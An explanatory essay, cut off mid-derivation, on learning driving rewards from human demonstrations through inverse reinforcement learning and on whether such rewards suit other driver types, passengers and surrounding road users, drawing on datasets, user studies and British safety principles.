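# Whether a reward learned from one type of driver is safe to use for other drivers in autonomous driving

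## How a self-driving planner learns a reward from human drivers

The planner in a self-driving system chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. Engineers can write its criteria by hand or infer them from recordings of people driving. Inferring them usually means learning a reward, a function that scores trajectories and is fitted so that those of the recorded drivers score near the top. The car's driving then reflects some of those drivers' habits, including how close they came to other cars and how much risk they took to save a few seconds.

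The recorded drivers, called demonstrators, are often not the people who later ride in the car, and the traffic around the car may behave differently from the traffic they drove in. The demonstrators may also belong to a particular driver type, a group who make similar trade-offs, such as cautious drivers, aggressive drivers, or the drivers of one country. Whether a reward learned from them is safe to use for other types depends first on what the reward contains.

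### Generate, score, drive

*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveIRL, a planner that the self-driving company Motional tested on the Las Vegas Strip. DriveIRL uses a simple version of the usual structure, with three stages. First, a hand-written generator produces 50 to 150 candidate trajectories, each a possible path and speed profile, ranging from a hard brake to moderate acceleration. Then a rule-based safety filter removes candidates that could end in a collision. Finally, a neural network scores the rest, and the car follows the highest-scoring one until the next planning cycle.

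Only the scoring is learned. The team trained the network on about 556 hours of expert driving, using a handful of measured properties for each candidate, including the time to collision (the seconds until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and course), the gap to the car ahead, the sharpest change in acceleration and the fit with the speed limit. When the team retrained the network without time to collision, its collision rate in replayed traffic rose from 0.001 to 0.055.

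According to Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, the strongest planners that run from sensor data to trajectory in a single network also generate candidates, score them and return the best. Their scorers, though, mostly learn from an automatic grader of safety, progress and comfort. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) reports that early scorers rated a candidate by its distance from the recorded human path and that later ones added rule-based metrics. The planner in that paper uses no human demonstrations. One reason to look beyond recordings is that a driving log holds a single trajectory per scene, as Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, so it doesn't record how people would judge the alternatives. A trajectory scorer therefore doesn't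 always reflect somebody's driving preferences. The problem of driver type arises where human choices or judgements did shape the score.

### Reward and policy

Engineers can also skip the scoring and train a policy, which is a rule or network that maps situations directly to driving actions. The simplest method is behaviour cloning. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) describes it as ordinary supervised learning, in which the network is adjusted until its actions in recorded situations match the recorded ones.

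The usual argument for learning a reward rather than a policy is that a reward transfers better to new environments. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues that even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward behind the behaviour stays valid. *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) adds that a reward scores every situation, including unusual ones, and can rank bad outcomes, so that hard braking is mildly undesirable and a collision is far worse. Behaviour cloning, by contrast, learns only from the situations in its dataset.

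Both points are sound, but they mostly concern new situations. The survey's condition for reusing a reward unchanged is that the new user has the same environment and goals as the old one, and a different type of driver may not have the same goals.

A learned reward can also score any trajectory, but its scores may be inaccurate for trajectories unlike those in its training data. Xu and colleagues used trained scorers to guide a search for trajectories outside the planners' usual candidates. Scorers trained on a fixed list of trajectories were accurate on that list, but so much less accurate on others that searching with them gave worse results than not searching. The search did work with a scorer whose training included freely generated trajectories. These scorers learned from an automatic grader, but I see no mechanism that would prevent the same problem in a scorer fitted to human choices.

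### From recorded choices to weights

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from observed behaviour, on the assumption that the behaviour roughly maximises it. In the most readable version the reward is a weighted sum. Each trajectory has features, which are measured properties such as time saved or closeness to another car, and each feature has a weight, the number saying how much it counts:

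R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fitted rewards of this form to drivers on US Highway 101. Their features cover speed, acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), the time gaps to the cars ahead and behind, collisions, and how much a manoeuvre forces other drivers to brake. They learned every weight from data except the collision weight, which they fixed at −10 because that made the model more accurate. DriveIRL also ends in a weighted sum, but the feature scores in that sum come from a network with about 88,700 adjustable parameters, which is too many for anyone to read the driver's trade-offs from them.

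The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem of inferring weights from behaviour ill-posed, since several rewards can lead to the same best behaviour. In the extreme case, if every weight is zero, all trajectories are equally good, so any driving is consistent with that reward. Real drivers are also inconsistent, so there may be no single reward that makes all their choices optimal.

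The standard way through comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They look for a probability distribution over trajectories whose average features match those in the recordings, and among all such distributions they take the one with maximum entropy, meaning the one that adds no further preferences of its own. For a choice among n candidates with a known outcome each, the result is that a driver picks candidate i with probability proportional to exp(reward):

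P(i) = exp(Rᵢ) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) + … + exp(Rₙ)]

Candidates with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen, and each additional point of reward multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A driver who follows this rule usually chooses a candidate with a high reward but sometimes chooses one with a lower reward.

In principle, the sum in the denominator covers every trajectory the driver could have taken. Computing it is infeasible for continuous motion, so Huang and colleagues sample about 30 candidates per scene by combining target speeds near the current one with staying in lane or moving to a neighbouring lane. The resulting probabilities are relative to those candidates.

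Fitting means adjusting the weights until the recorded trajectories are as probable as possible. For each feature, the program takes the average in the recordings, subtracts the average that the current weights predict, and moves the weight in the direction of the difference. If demonstrators keep more distance than the model predicts, the weight on closeness falls. The process stops when the averages agree, apart from small corrections against overfitting.

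Ziebart and colleagues applied this to route choice, using over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. They called the result the drivers' "collective utility function". It is an early example of a pooled reward, a single reward fitted to many drivers' data as if they all wanted the same thing. On trips kept out of the fitting, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model that predicted the fastest route. They split the data by trip, not by driver, so the result applies to new trips by the same group of drivers.

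A reward can also come from preference comparisons, in which a person judges which of two trajectories is better. The usual model here is the Bradley-Terry rule:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

This is the maximum-entropy choice rule with only two candidates. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) applies it to driving, with annotators who watch pairs of trajectories and mark the more ethically appropriate one. Comparisons can cover manoeuvres that the annotators would never perform, and they show how people judge the alternatives, which driving logs do not. The problem of mixed preferences remains. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the rule's assumptions include that a single number captures preference and that it doesn't matter which annotator answered, and the assumptions often fail in practice.

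### Two drivers at the same merge

A constructed example shows how much the weights can matter. A car needs to join a busy lane, and its planner has three candidate plans. The planner scores each plan on the seconds it saves and its closeness to the nearest car, with closeness measured from 0 to 1. A cautious driver has weights of 0.5 and −5 on these features, and an aggressive driver has weights of 1 and −2.

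| Candidate | Seconds saved | Closeness | Cautious: reward | Cautious: chosen | Aggressive: reward | Aggressive: chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 59% | 0 | 7% |
| Merge gently | 2 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 36% | 1.4 | 29% |
| Cut in | 4 | 0.9 | −2.5 | 5% | 2.2 | 64% |

The cautious driver's reward for cutting in is 0.5 × 4 − 5 × 0.9 = −2.5, and exp(−2.5) = 0.08. The exponential is exp(0) = 1 for waiting and exp(−0.5) = 0.61 for the gentle merge, so cutting in makes up about 5 per cent of the sum of the three.

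The ratio of the weights gives the time each driver would need to save to accept one more unit of closeness, which is ten seconds for the cautious driver and two for the aggressive driver. Cutting in adds 0.9 units of closeness and saves four seconds. That is worthwhile for the aggressive driver, who would need to save only 1.8 seconds, but not for the cautious driver, who would need to save nine. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the cautious driver would prefer waiting about 92 per cent of the time, and the aggressive driver would prefer cutting in about 90 per cent of the time.

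If the recordings come from aggressive drivers and the fit recovers their weights perfectly, a planner with that reward cuts in. Cutting in scores 2.5 below waiting by a cautious passenger's own weights, and that passenger would choose it about one time in twenty. Nothing has malfunctioned, since the features are also correct and the planner has found the top-scoring candidate.

The planner also behaves more extremely than the people it learned from. The aggressive driver cuts in on 64 per cent of such occasions and otherwise does something gentler. A planner that always takes the highest-scoring action cuts in every time, because the maximum-entropy rule is used only to model drivers' choices when fitting the reward, not to choose actions on the road.

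With a readable reward, an engineer can change how the car drives by editing a weight. In this example, if the engineer keeps the aggressive driver's weight on time but changes the weight on closeness from −2 to −5, the scores become 0 for waiting, 0.5 for merging gently and −0.5 for cutting in, so the car merges gently. The engineer can't make the same edit to a policy cloned from that driver, because the policy has no explicit weight on closeness.

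### What "generalises to other drivers" can mean

The claim that a reward generalises to other drivers can mean that it predicts how those drivers behave, that it suits them as passengers, or that it is safe when they are driving the surrounding cars. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

Prediction is the easiest to test because it only requires recordings of the other drivers. But in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of how models learn people's travel choices, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) stress that matching observed paths is not the same as recovering preferences. Under their grading, a test on held-out trajectories supports claims only about the population and network it used, so a claim about transfer needs a test in which those change.

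As passengers, people may not want a car to drive as they do. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) recorded 15 students driving in a simulator and later drove them around in several styles, including their own, without telling them which was theirs. On the whole, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own. A car using a reward that perfectly predicted these students' driving would therefore have driven too aggressively for many of them.

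The sample is tiny, but *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), another simulator study, also found that only some participants preferred their own style and that most favoured a more passive one. The effect probably varies. *Should my automated car drive as I do?* (Delmas, Camps and Lemercier, 2023) asked 103 people about written scenarios and found that they preferred an automated car to drive slightly slower than they do. Participants with the most trust in automated cars wanted nearly their own speed, and the earlier studies it reviews mostly found a preference for a familiar style.

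Safety in traffic depends on people whose preferences the reward may not include. In the example, cutting in has a closeness of 0.9, which a planner can only calculate by predicting what the car behind will do. Huang and colleagues had surrounding cars follow their recorded paths until the gap became too small, then brake according to a standard car-following formula. They acknowledge that this may bias the estimates. Where drivers brake later than the formula predicts, the same cut-in leaves a smaller gap, even if the reward describes the demonstrator exactly and the passenger is comfortable with the driving. Simulation may not reveal this problem because, as Rahmani and colleagues point out, popular simulators move the surrounding cars by simple rules or by replaying recordings, and so miss much of the variety in how real people drive.

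Tests at Motional show that a planner can match human driving more closely in simulation and still be less safe on the road. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares DriveIRL with a successor, TreeIRL, which finds its candidates by searching possible futures. Both scorers learned from the same 1,360 hours of expert driving. In 7,051 simulated scenarios, DriveIRL stayed closer to the human expert, with an average error of 3.53 metres against 3.75, and the two had the same collision rate to two decimal places. On public roads in Las Vegas, the safety driver had to take over from DriveIRL for safety reasons every 1.43 miles, and from TreeIRL every 17.89 miles.

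Those figures come from only 64 and 268 miles of driving. The takeovers were judgement calls, and later simulation showed that a substantial number of them had not been needed to prevent a collision. The comparison also varied the source of the candidates, not the driver type, so it doesn't measure the effect of changing the driver type. It does show that a planner can be closer to the expert in simulation and still need far more takeovers than another planner.

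In the same tests, adding a safety filter to DriveIRL made it safer but less comfortable. With the filter, it drove 6.76 miles between safety takeovers, nearly five times as far as without it. However, the test team noted an uncomfortable moment every 1.05 miles, compared with every 1.74 miles without the filter.

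## Establish whose driving the data shows and whose preferences the car should serve

In the merging example, a reward that perfectly fit aggressive drivers still produced a car that cuts in. Anyone judging a learned reward therefore needs to know who the demonstrators were, how they got into the data, and what the developers later removed. Someone also has to decide whom the car should serve, because a recording of how one person drove doesn't show whether a car should drive that way for someone else.

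### Who was driving

Much of the research on driving rewards uses public datasets that cover very different people. For NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation), the US Department of Transportation filmed ordinary American motorists from tall buildings in 2005 and 2006, including the Highway 101 drivers that Huang and colleagues modelled. *The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes NGSIM and introduces a German counterpart, filmed from a drone hovering beside motorways near Cologne.

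Motional, the company behind DriveIRL, also produced the nuPlan dataset, whose drivers were at work. According to *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024), these vehicle operators drove minivans along known routes, such as those between the Las Vegas casinos, and were told to drive naturally and safely.

| | NGSIM (highways) | highD | nuPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
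| Drivers | Passing motorists | Passing motorists | Vehicle operators |
| Instructions | None | None | Drive naturally and safely |
| Places | Two sites in California | Six sites near Cologne | Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh, Singapore |
| Recording time | 90 minutes | 16.5 hours | 1,282 hours |
| Road in view | 500 to 640 metres | About 420 metres | Whole routes |
| Conditions | 2005–2006 | 2017–2018, sunny and windless, 8 am to 5 pm | No night or heavy rain |

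A typical vehicle in highD is on camera for under 14 seconds. The dataset has 110,000 vehicles but only 5,600 complete lane changes, so about 95% of drivers made none while being filmed. A lane-changing reward fitted to highD describes the other 5%, and people who change lanes often are probably overrepresented in that group. Fourteen seconds is also very little data for estimating one person's trade-offs.

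Krajewski and colleagues consider it an advantage that drivers can't be identified from the drone's height. This protects privacy, but it also means that an auditor can't find out how old or experienced the drivers were, or whether some of them were drunk or on the phone. highD also covers a narrow range of traffic. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), which uses highD to build test scenarios for lane-keeping systems, notes that it contains mainly higher-speed driving and that recordings of traffic jams would have suited the purpose better. A reward learned from highD therefore has little data behind it for driving in a queue.

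Motorists who don't notice the camera at least drive as they normally would, and Krajewski and colleagues rate other methods lower on this. Volunteers who carry recording equipment in their own cars know it is there and may not represent drivers in general. A test car covered in sensors can change how people drive around it, which matters for nuPlan because a planner also learns from the surrounding traffic. But that may be the right traffic for an equally conspicuous robotaxi to learn from.

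The instruction to nuPlan's operators combines two aims that can conflict, because natural driving often includes some speeding and some short gaps. Each operator had to decide individually how to resolve that conflict. The paper's account of the data collection doesn't give the number of operators or explain how the company chose them. If the team was small, the 1,282 hours of data would show how only a few people drive.

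Karnchanachari and colleagues point out that the Argoverse, Waymo and Lyft datasets mix manual with automated driving, and warn that a planner trained on them may imitate less desirable behaviour. A reward fitted to such logs would partly reflect the choices of an earlier self-driving system.

Later papers don't always report these details accurately. *CarPlanner* (2025) describes nuPlan as over 1,500 hours of driving by "human expert drivers", but the dataset's own paper reports 1,282 hours by vehicle operators. In this field "expert" often just means whoever supplied the demonstrations, so the word isn't evidence of skill. An auditor should check the original documentation.

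Processing can distort the data as well. Raw NGSIM trajectories include collisions that never happened and physically implausible accelerations, and these errors would affect a learned reward that counts closeness or hard braking. In nuPlan, software infers the state of each traffic light from how vehicles move, treating movement through a junction as a sign of green. A driver who ran a red light could therefore cause the light to be labeled green, which would hide the violation.

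### Who chose the drives

Companies with cars on the road can record far more driving than any research team, so they have to choose what to keep. Elon Musk told Fortune (2015) that each driver using Tesla's Autopilot becomes an "expert trainer" for it. By 2023 the company was apparently more selective. Isaacson (2023) reports in *AI for cars*, an excerpt from his biography of Musk, that Tesla's newest software had learned to drive from video of humans driving. In a longer passage, reproduced on a Tesla owners' forum as *Cars that learn from humans*, an engineer says the team used human driving only when the person "handled a situation well". Staff graded customers' clips, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do".

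That account comes from an insider who spoke to a biographer. Reuters (2026) confirms from other sources that Tesla employs data labelers who annotate good and bad driving, but it doesn't confirm the Uber instruction. The clips in its report come from cars using Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software, not from customers driving by hand. Reuters interviewed nine former labelers and a former engineer but did not see the videos, and Tesla did not answer its detailed questions.

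Five of the labelers said that the workplace was hectic, that priorities changed with directives from Musk and the engineers, and that low pay and monotony kept turnover high. Five also said that the clips regularly showed speeding, which engineers and others higher up treated as a low priority.

These accounts describe a network that imitates driving, but selecting the clips would affect an explicit learned reward in the same way. Once staff grade the clips, the selected data reflects the graders' taste and their managers' priorities as well as the customers' driving. If managers don't mind speeding, drives that include it stay in the training data, and a reward fitted to those drives will treat speeding as normal. The five-star standard is also biased, because Uber ratings come from passengers and not from other road users, such as a cyclist the car overtakes.

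Preference comparisons depend on raters even more, because the raters supply all the training data. An auditor would want to know where the raters live, whether they drive, what instructions they had, how often they agreed with each other, and whether they watched the manoeuvre from above or from a passenger's seat. There seems to be little public information about the raters who compare driving, and the Tesla reporting comes about as close as any source to describing them.

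Some evidence suggests that the choice of raters matters. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) covers six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers. Participants discussed the "careful and competent" driver, the standard that British law sets for self-driving cars. Many drivers thought that most people already meet this standard, but many non-drivers disagreed and said they feel unsafe on the road. Rural participants cared more about speed and visibility, while urban participants cared more about pedestrians. Six workshops can't measure the size of these differences, but a pool of raters who all drive, or who all live in one city, would probably miss them.

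### Whether people want a car that drives as they do

A car could avoid inheriting a stranger's habits by learning from its passenger, but this only works if people want a car to drive as they do. Basu and colleagues found a preference for defensive driving in their simulator, which suggests that many people don't. Each student rode through four tasks in four styles: their own, a defensive one, an aggressive one and another participant's. The students' preferred style differed significantly from their actual style (p = 0.012), and nine of the 15 preferred another style to their own on at least one task.

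On each task, 80 to 93 per cent of the students preferred the driving style they believed was closest to their own, and the correlation between preferred and perceived style was 0.86. But 46 to 67 per cent misidentified their own style, and the correlation between perceived and actual style was only 0.40. A passenger who asks for a car that drives "like me" may therefore want a different style from the one a car would learn from recordings of their driving.

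The experiment is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests, because the main test treats about 60 comparisons from 15 students as independent. When the tasks were tested separately, only two of the four showed a significant effect, and on one task the students preferred a more aggressive style than their own. The simulator also didn't move, so nobody felt the braking.

*Do Passengers Want Self-driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* (Galoustian, 2021) reports similar results from a much larger survey at Florida Atlantic University. Researchers asked 352 people 46 questions about how they drive and how they would expect a self-driving car to drive. Most wanted the car to drive like them, but less aggressively. Among those who trusted the technology, the two sets of answers didn't differ significantly, which fits what Delmas and colleagues found about trust and speed.

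Nobody in the survey took a ride, and the comparison relies on people describing their own driving, which Basu's students did badly. Most survey respondents also wanted a gentler style than the one they reported, whereas the students wanted the style they believed was theirs. The respondents may have been imagining software they didn't trust, while the students were judging rides they had just taken.

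In *Drivers’ Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, Peng, Merat and colleagues (2022) used a moving simulator to take 24 people along five miles of simulated English road in three driving styles. Two styles were recordings of human drivers, one defensive and one aggressive. The third came from a neural network trained to imitate ten earlier participants. The 24 riders found the defensive recording clearly the most comfortable.

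The paper concludes that participants found both human styles more comfortable than the machine-learned one, but the evidence for the aggressive recording is weak. Participants rated it slightly more comfortable than the learned controller during the drives (p = 0.04), but their ratings after each full drive didn't differ significantly (p = 0.49). Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they trained the network on few people and used simple, hand-tuned software to carry out its plans, so the result doesn't show that people dislike learned driving in general.

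Their comparison of participants by sensation seeking, a questionnaire measure related to risk-taking, is more useful here. The 11 high scorers found the aggressive recording about as natural as the defensive one, with "natural" defined in the instructions as closest to one's own driving. Yet they found the defensive recording more comfortable, by at least as wide a margin as the low scorers did. The high scorers seem to have recognised the aggressive style as their own but not wanted to be driven that way.

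Not everyone prefers gentler driving. Peng and colleagues cite an experiment by Hartwich and colleagues (2018) in which drivers aged 25 to 35 liked a replay of their own driving, while drivers aged 65 to 84 preferred the younger group's faster style. A reward learned from the older drivers' own driving would be too cautious for them as passengers.

Preferences may also change with experience. The University of Warwick's *Do passengers prefer autonomous vehicles driven like machines or like humans?* (2019) describes a trial in which 43 volunteers each took four rides in self-driving pods around a warehouse. For half of them, the pod drove with machine efficiency. For the other half, it imitated a human driver, stopping at every junction and edging forward as if to look. Over the four rides, average trust rose from 63 to 69 in the machine-like pods and from 59 to 67 in the human-like ones.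 These increases were larger than the differences between the two styles, so a rating from a first ride may be a poor basis for a permanent setting.

These experiments measured different things (preference, comfort, trust and expectations), so counting how many favour each side is of little use. They do support driving defensively by default while accommodating passengers who want another style. They also suggest learning a passenger's wishes from their ratings of rides instead of recordings of their own driving. None of them measured how the preferred style affects anyone outside the car.

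### The case for driving like the locals

A car that ignores local habits can be dangerous even when it keeps to every rule. Other drivers know things that the car doesn't, and their behaviour reveals some of them. Landolfi and Dragan (2018), in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, built this idea into a planner. They started with a reward whose weights came from inverse reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty for behaving differently from nearby cars:

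R_total = R_own − β × Σ (distance from the neighbours' average ÷ variance among the neighbours)

The sum runs over features of movement, such as speed and direction, and over groups of cars, such as those in the same lane. The number β sets how much conformity counts. Dividing by the variance makes the car conform more to groups whose cars move alike. If three cars drive at 74, 75 and 76 mph, their average is 75 and the variance is 1. If they drive at 55, 75 and 95 mph, the average is the same but the variance is 400, so the pull towards 75 is 400 times weaker.

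In simulation, this car swerved around a stalled vehicle that it couldn't detect, because every car ahead had swerved at that spot. The same planner without the penalty crashed. The conforming car also moved over for an ambulance, although it had no rule for doing so. But when three cars in front left the highway, it followed them and took the wrong exit, and when all the other cars were speeding, it sped up too, though not to their full speed.

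Participants who compared the two cars preferred the conforming one, and most of the disadvantages did not change their preference. They still preferred it after the researchers removed the collision scenario, whether they imagined themselves as passengers or as other drivers.

The method can't identify why the neighbours agree. The variance is low both when drivers all swerve at one spot, probably to avoid something, and when they all speed, perhaps simply out of habit. Copying the swerve is valuable, but copying the speeding only spreads the habit. One argument for keeping pace even then is that a slow car can hold up traffic and irritate the people behind it. The evidence that it irritates them is slight. In the British government's consultation on safety standards, one respondent suggested that overly cautious self-driving cars could provoke more aggressive human driving.

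A planner can also expect a custom without following it. In Pittsburgh, nuPlan recorded that oncoming drivers often let the first left-turning car go ahead of them when the light turns green. A car there has to expect such turns or it may hit someone making one. But if a planner in Las Vegas used a pooled reward that had picked up this habit, the car could turn across drivers who don't intend to wait. A planner therefore needs local recordings to predict the traffic, even if its own reward comes from elsewhere.

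### The careful and competent driver

British law sets a standard for self-driving vehicles that doesn't depend on what passengers prefer or how most drivers behave. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, with the aim that these vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and that British roads will be safer with them than without them. Under section 1, a vehicle must be able to travel both safely and legally, where "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

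"Careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for judging whether a human is driving safely, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026). The draft principles in the department's *Automated vehicles* (2026) place this standard above the average driver, because the average includes people who are distracted or drunk and people who have the skill but don't always take care.

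Maximum-entropy fitting matches the averages in the recordings, so a reward fitted to whoever happened to drive past is fitted to the population average, which by the department's reasoning is below the legal standard. More data from the same motorists would only reproduce that average more precisely.

Under the tenth draft principle, data from human drivers used in a safety assessment should represent comparable places and circumstances, and sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and following the rules. None of the datasets above would satisfy this alone. The motorists in NGSIM and highD were driving in other countries, and nobody can check whether they were sober or paying attention. nuPlan's operators fit the conduct requirements better because of the instructions they were given, but traffic keeps to the right in three of their four cities.

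The standard is harder to turn into numbers. The department considered a target such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but rejected it because early deployments will be too small to give statistically significant results and collision figures are available only once the vehicles are on the road. The draft instead lists behaviours, including anticipating hazards, driving predictably and adapting to the weather. An assessor can observe these, but the list doesn't specify how much closer the car may get to other road users to avoid a given delay, and the weights of a reward must.

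The department reports that RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, is considering a test for lane-keeping systems that defines a careful and competent driver as one who would qualify for admission to driving examiners' training. RDW intends the definition for assessing vehicles, but a developer could also use it to choose demonstrators. Even an examiner's driving, however, would show only how that person drives in the recorded situations.

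The British principles are not yet in force. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, from October 2026, says the Department for Transport is analysing responses to the consultation and Parliament must then approve the final version. The department's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for the detailed regulations, so the wording that matters to developers could still change. techUK, a trade body, supports the standard and wants flexibility in applying it.

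Other countries are moving in a similar direction. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for automated driving, which require systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The law firm Bennett Jones, in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), adds that the systems can't rely on self-modifying, real-time learning. That would presumably rule out a car that changes its own reward during a journey to suit the passenger, but not a choice between settings that the manufacturer tested beforehand. The United States is at an earlier stage. According to Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, the country's road safety regulator plans to define "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them, and will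 begin by asking for comments.

### When the claims conflict

People outside the car bear part of the risk, but they don't buy the car, rate it or choose its settings. Under the sixth British draft principle, vehicles should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. A reward that made passengers safer and cyclists less safe could violate that principle even if total injuries fell. Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous*, think the seventh principle is too soft because its standard is only to "be considerate around" vulnerable people, which sounds weaker than careful and competent driving.

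Public opinion appears to support limits on what a passenger can ask for. The Rees Jeffreys Road Fund reports on a survey of more than 2,000 people and two workshops about how a self-driving bus should behave. They found broad support for the view that self-driving vehicles shouldn't take risks to save time or money. A bus isn't a private car, and people often endorse principles that they don't follow when they are late. The finding is still relevant because a reward also weighs time against risk whenever it scores a merge.

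Tesla's experience shows what can happen when a passenger's preferences have too much influence. A former labeler told Reuters that after the company introduced a "Mad Max" mode for more aggressive driving, cars regularly exceeded speed limits by 20 to 30 mph. Some customers no doubt wanted to drive that fast, but it is far outside what a careful and competent driver would do, and the pedestrians on those streets had no say in the setting.

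It makes sense, then, for the planner to rule out manoeuvres that are illegal or unsafe for other road users, and to use the passenger's preferences to choose among the rest. In the merging example, suppose a careful and competent driver wouldn't cut in with such a small gap. The planner drops that candidate whatever its score, and uses local data to predict whether the driver behind will make room for a gentler merge. If so, the gentle merge scores 1.4 under the aggressive passenger's weights and waiting scores 0, so the car merges. Under the cautious passenger's weights, the same merge scores −0.5, so the car waits. The car still drives differently for each passenger, without forcing the car behind to brake.

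## Work out what demonstrations can and cannot reveal about a driver

The merging example gave the passengers' weights. In practice, a developer has to infer weights from how people drove, and some stay unknown no matter how many hours of driving the developer records. A reward can therefore closely reproduce its demonstrators' driving and still mispredict what they would do in different traffic.

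### Copying good and bad drivers alike

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) tests whether a program can pick up different driving styles in a simple highway simulator. The car moves at a fixed 56 mph, faster than all the other traffic, and can only steer into one of three lanes or off the road on either side. One of the researchers drove in five styles for two minutes each. In the "nice" style, the driver put avoiding collisions first and favoured the right lane. In the "nasty" style, the driver hit as many cars as possible.

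The program scored driving with a weighted sum of 15 features, which recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. It repeatedly chose weights, computed the best driving for them and compared its average features with the demonstrator's. In all five cases the learned driving resembled the demonstration. Collisions took up 11.7 per cent of the nasty demonstration and 13.3 per cent of the driving learned from it, and the fitted weight on collisions was positive. For the nice style, the weight was negative and collisions almost disappeared.

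In this experiment, only one person acted out the driving styles, in a simplified environment, and the researchers chose the final version of each learned style by inspection. The result still shows that nothing in the method favours good driving.

Abbeel and Ng guarantee that the learned driving will score about as well as the demonstrator on the demonstrator's unknown reward, if that reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. Two ways of driving with the same average feature values earn the same total reward under any weights, so the program doesn't need to find the demonstrator's weights. The guarantee covers only the traffic in which the averages match, and Abbeel and Ng say that the program may never recover the true reward.

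The published weights show why this matters. Two of the styles had the same 6 per cent collision rate, but one demonstrator drove beside the road and came back onto it to hit cars, while the other stayed in the middle lane and ignored everyone. The fitted collision weight was 0.108 for the first and 0.009 for the second, presumably because a strong preference for the middle lane already accounts for the second driver's crashes. The middle-lane reward also penalised the right lane almost twice as heavily as the left, although the demonstrator never entered either and the style involved no preference between them.

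Six years later, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, taught programs to imitate a "lawful" and an "outlaw" driver and tested them on a new stretch of highway. Judging by what the researchers counted as violations, the lawful driver kept its speed down in the right lane and the outlaw slowed near police cars. They averaged almost the same speed (2.41 and 2.38 on the simulator's scale), so the styles differed mainly in where each driver sped.

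The researchers' own method, which selects and combines features, came close to both speeds and mispredicted 23 to 24 per cent of choices. Abbeel and Ng's method, given many irrelevant features, drove at a speed of about 1 and mispredicted 39 per cent, hardly better than a random policy. A third method matched the lawful driver's average speed exactly and mispredicted 24 per cent, but its car sometimes sped in the right lane, which a check of the averages alone would have missed.

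### Weights that the choices leave open

The choice rule itself shows which weights a recording can't determine. Suppose that one feature, with weight w, has the same value c in every candidate trajectory, and that R stands for the rest of the reward. The feature then contributes the same factor, exp(wc), to the top of the fraction and to every term at the bottom:

P(i) = exp(wc) exp(Rᵢ) / [exp(wc) exp(R₁) + … + exp(wc) exp(Rₙ)] = exp(Rᵢ) / [exp(R₁) + … + exp(Rₙ)]

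Motorway recordings such as highD contain no cyclists, so closeness to cyclists is zero in every candidate. The weight on closeness therefore cancels out, and every value of it fits the data equally well. Developers usually add a regulariser, a penalty on large weights that guards against overfitting. Because the data don't constrain this weight, the regulariser sets it to zero. The learned reward would then not penalise passing close to a cyclist in a city, however many hours of motorway driving it was learned from.

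Weather cancels too, but this is harmless because the weather is the same whatever the driver does, so it can't affect a choice by itself. However, people may keep a larger gap when it rains. A developer can represent this with a feature that multiplies rain by closeness, which varies between candidates. The feature's weight can be learned only if some of the recordings include rain, and highD's don't.

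Features that always change together cause a related problem. If every manoeuvre that gets twice as close to another car also makes that car brake twice as hard, the data determine the combined effect of the two weights but not how much each contributes. A reward that puts all the weight on closeness predicts the same choices as one that puts it all on braking, until the car meets drivers who don't brake.

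Collisions cause a different problem. If some candidates crash and no demonstrator ever chose one of those, the recorded average for crashes is zero, but the predicted average is always slightly above zero. Each step of the fitting therefore makes the collision weight more negative. The likelihood keeps improving as the weight goes towards minus infinity, so the weight has no best value.

In practice the regulariser stops the process. Take 1,000 scenes, each with a safe candidate and a crashing one that are otherwise equally good, and a regulariser that subtracts ½λw² from the log-likelihood. The weight settles where the two forces balance:

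1,000 × P(crash) = λ × |w|

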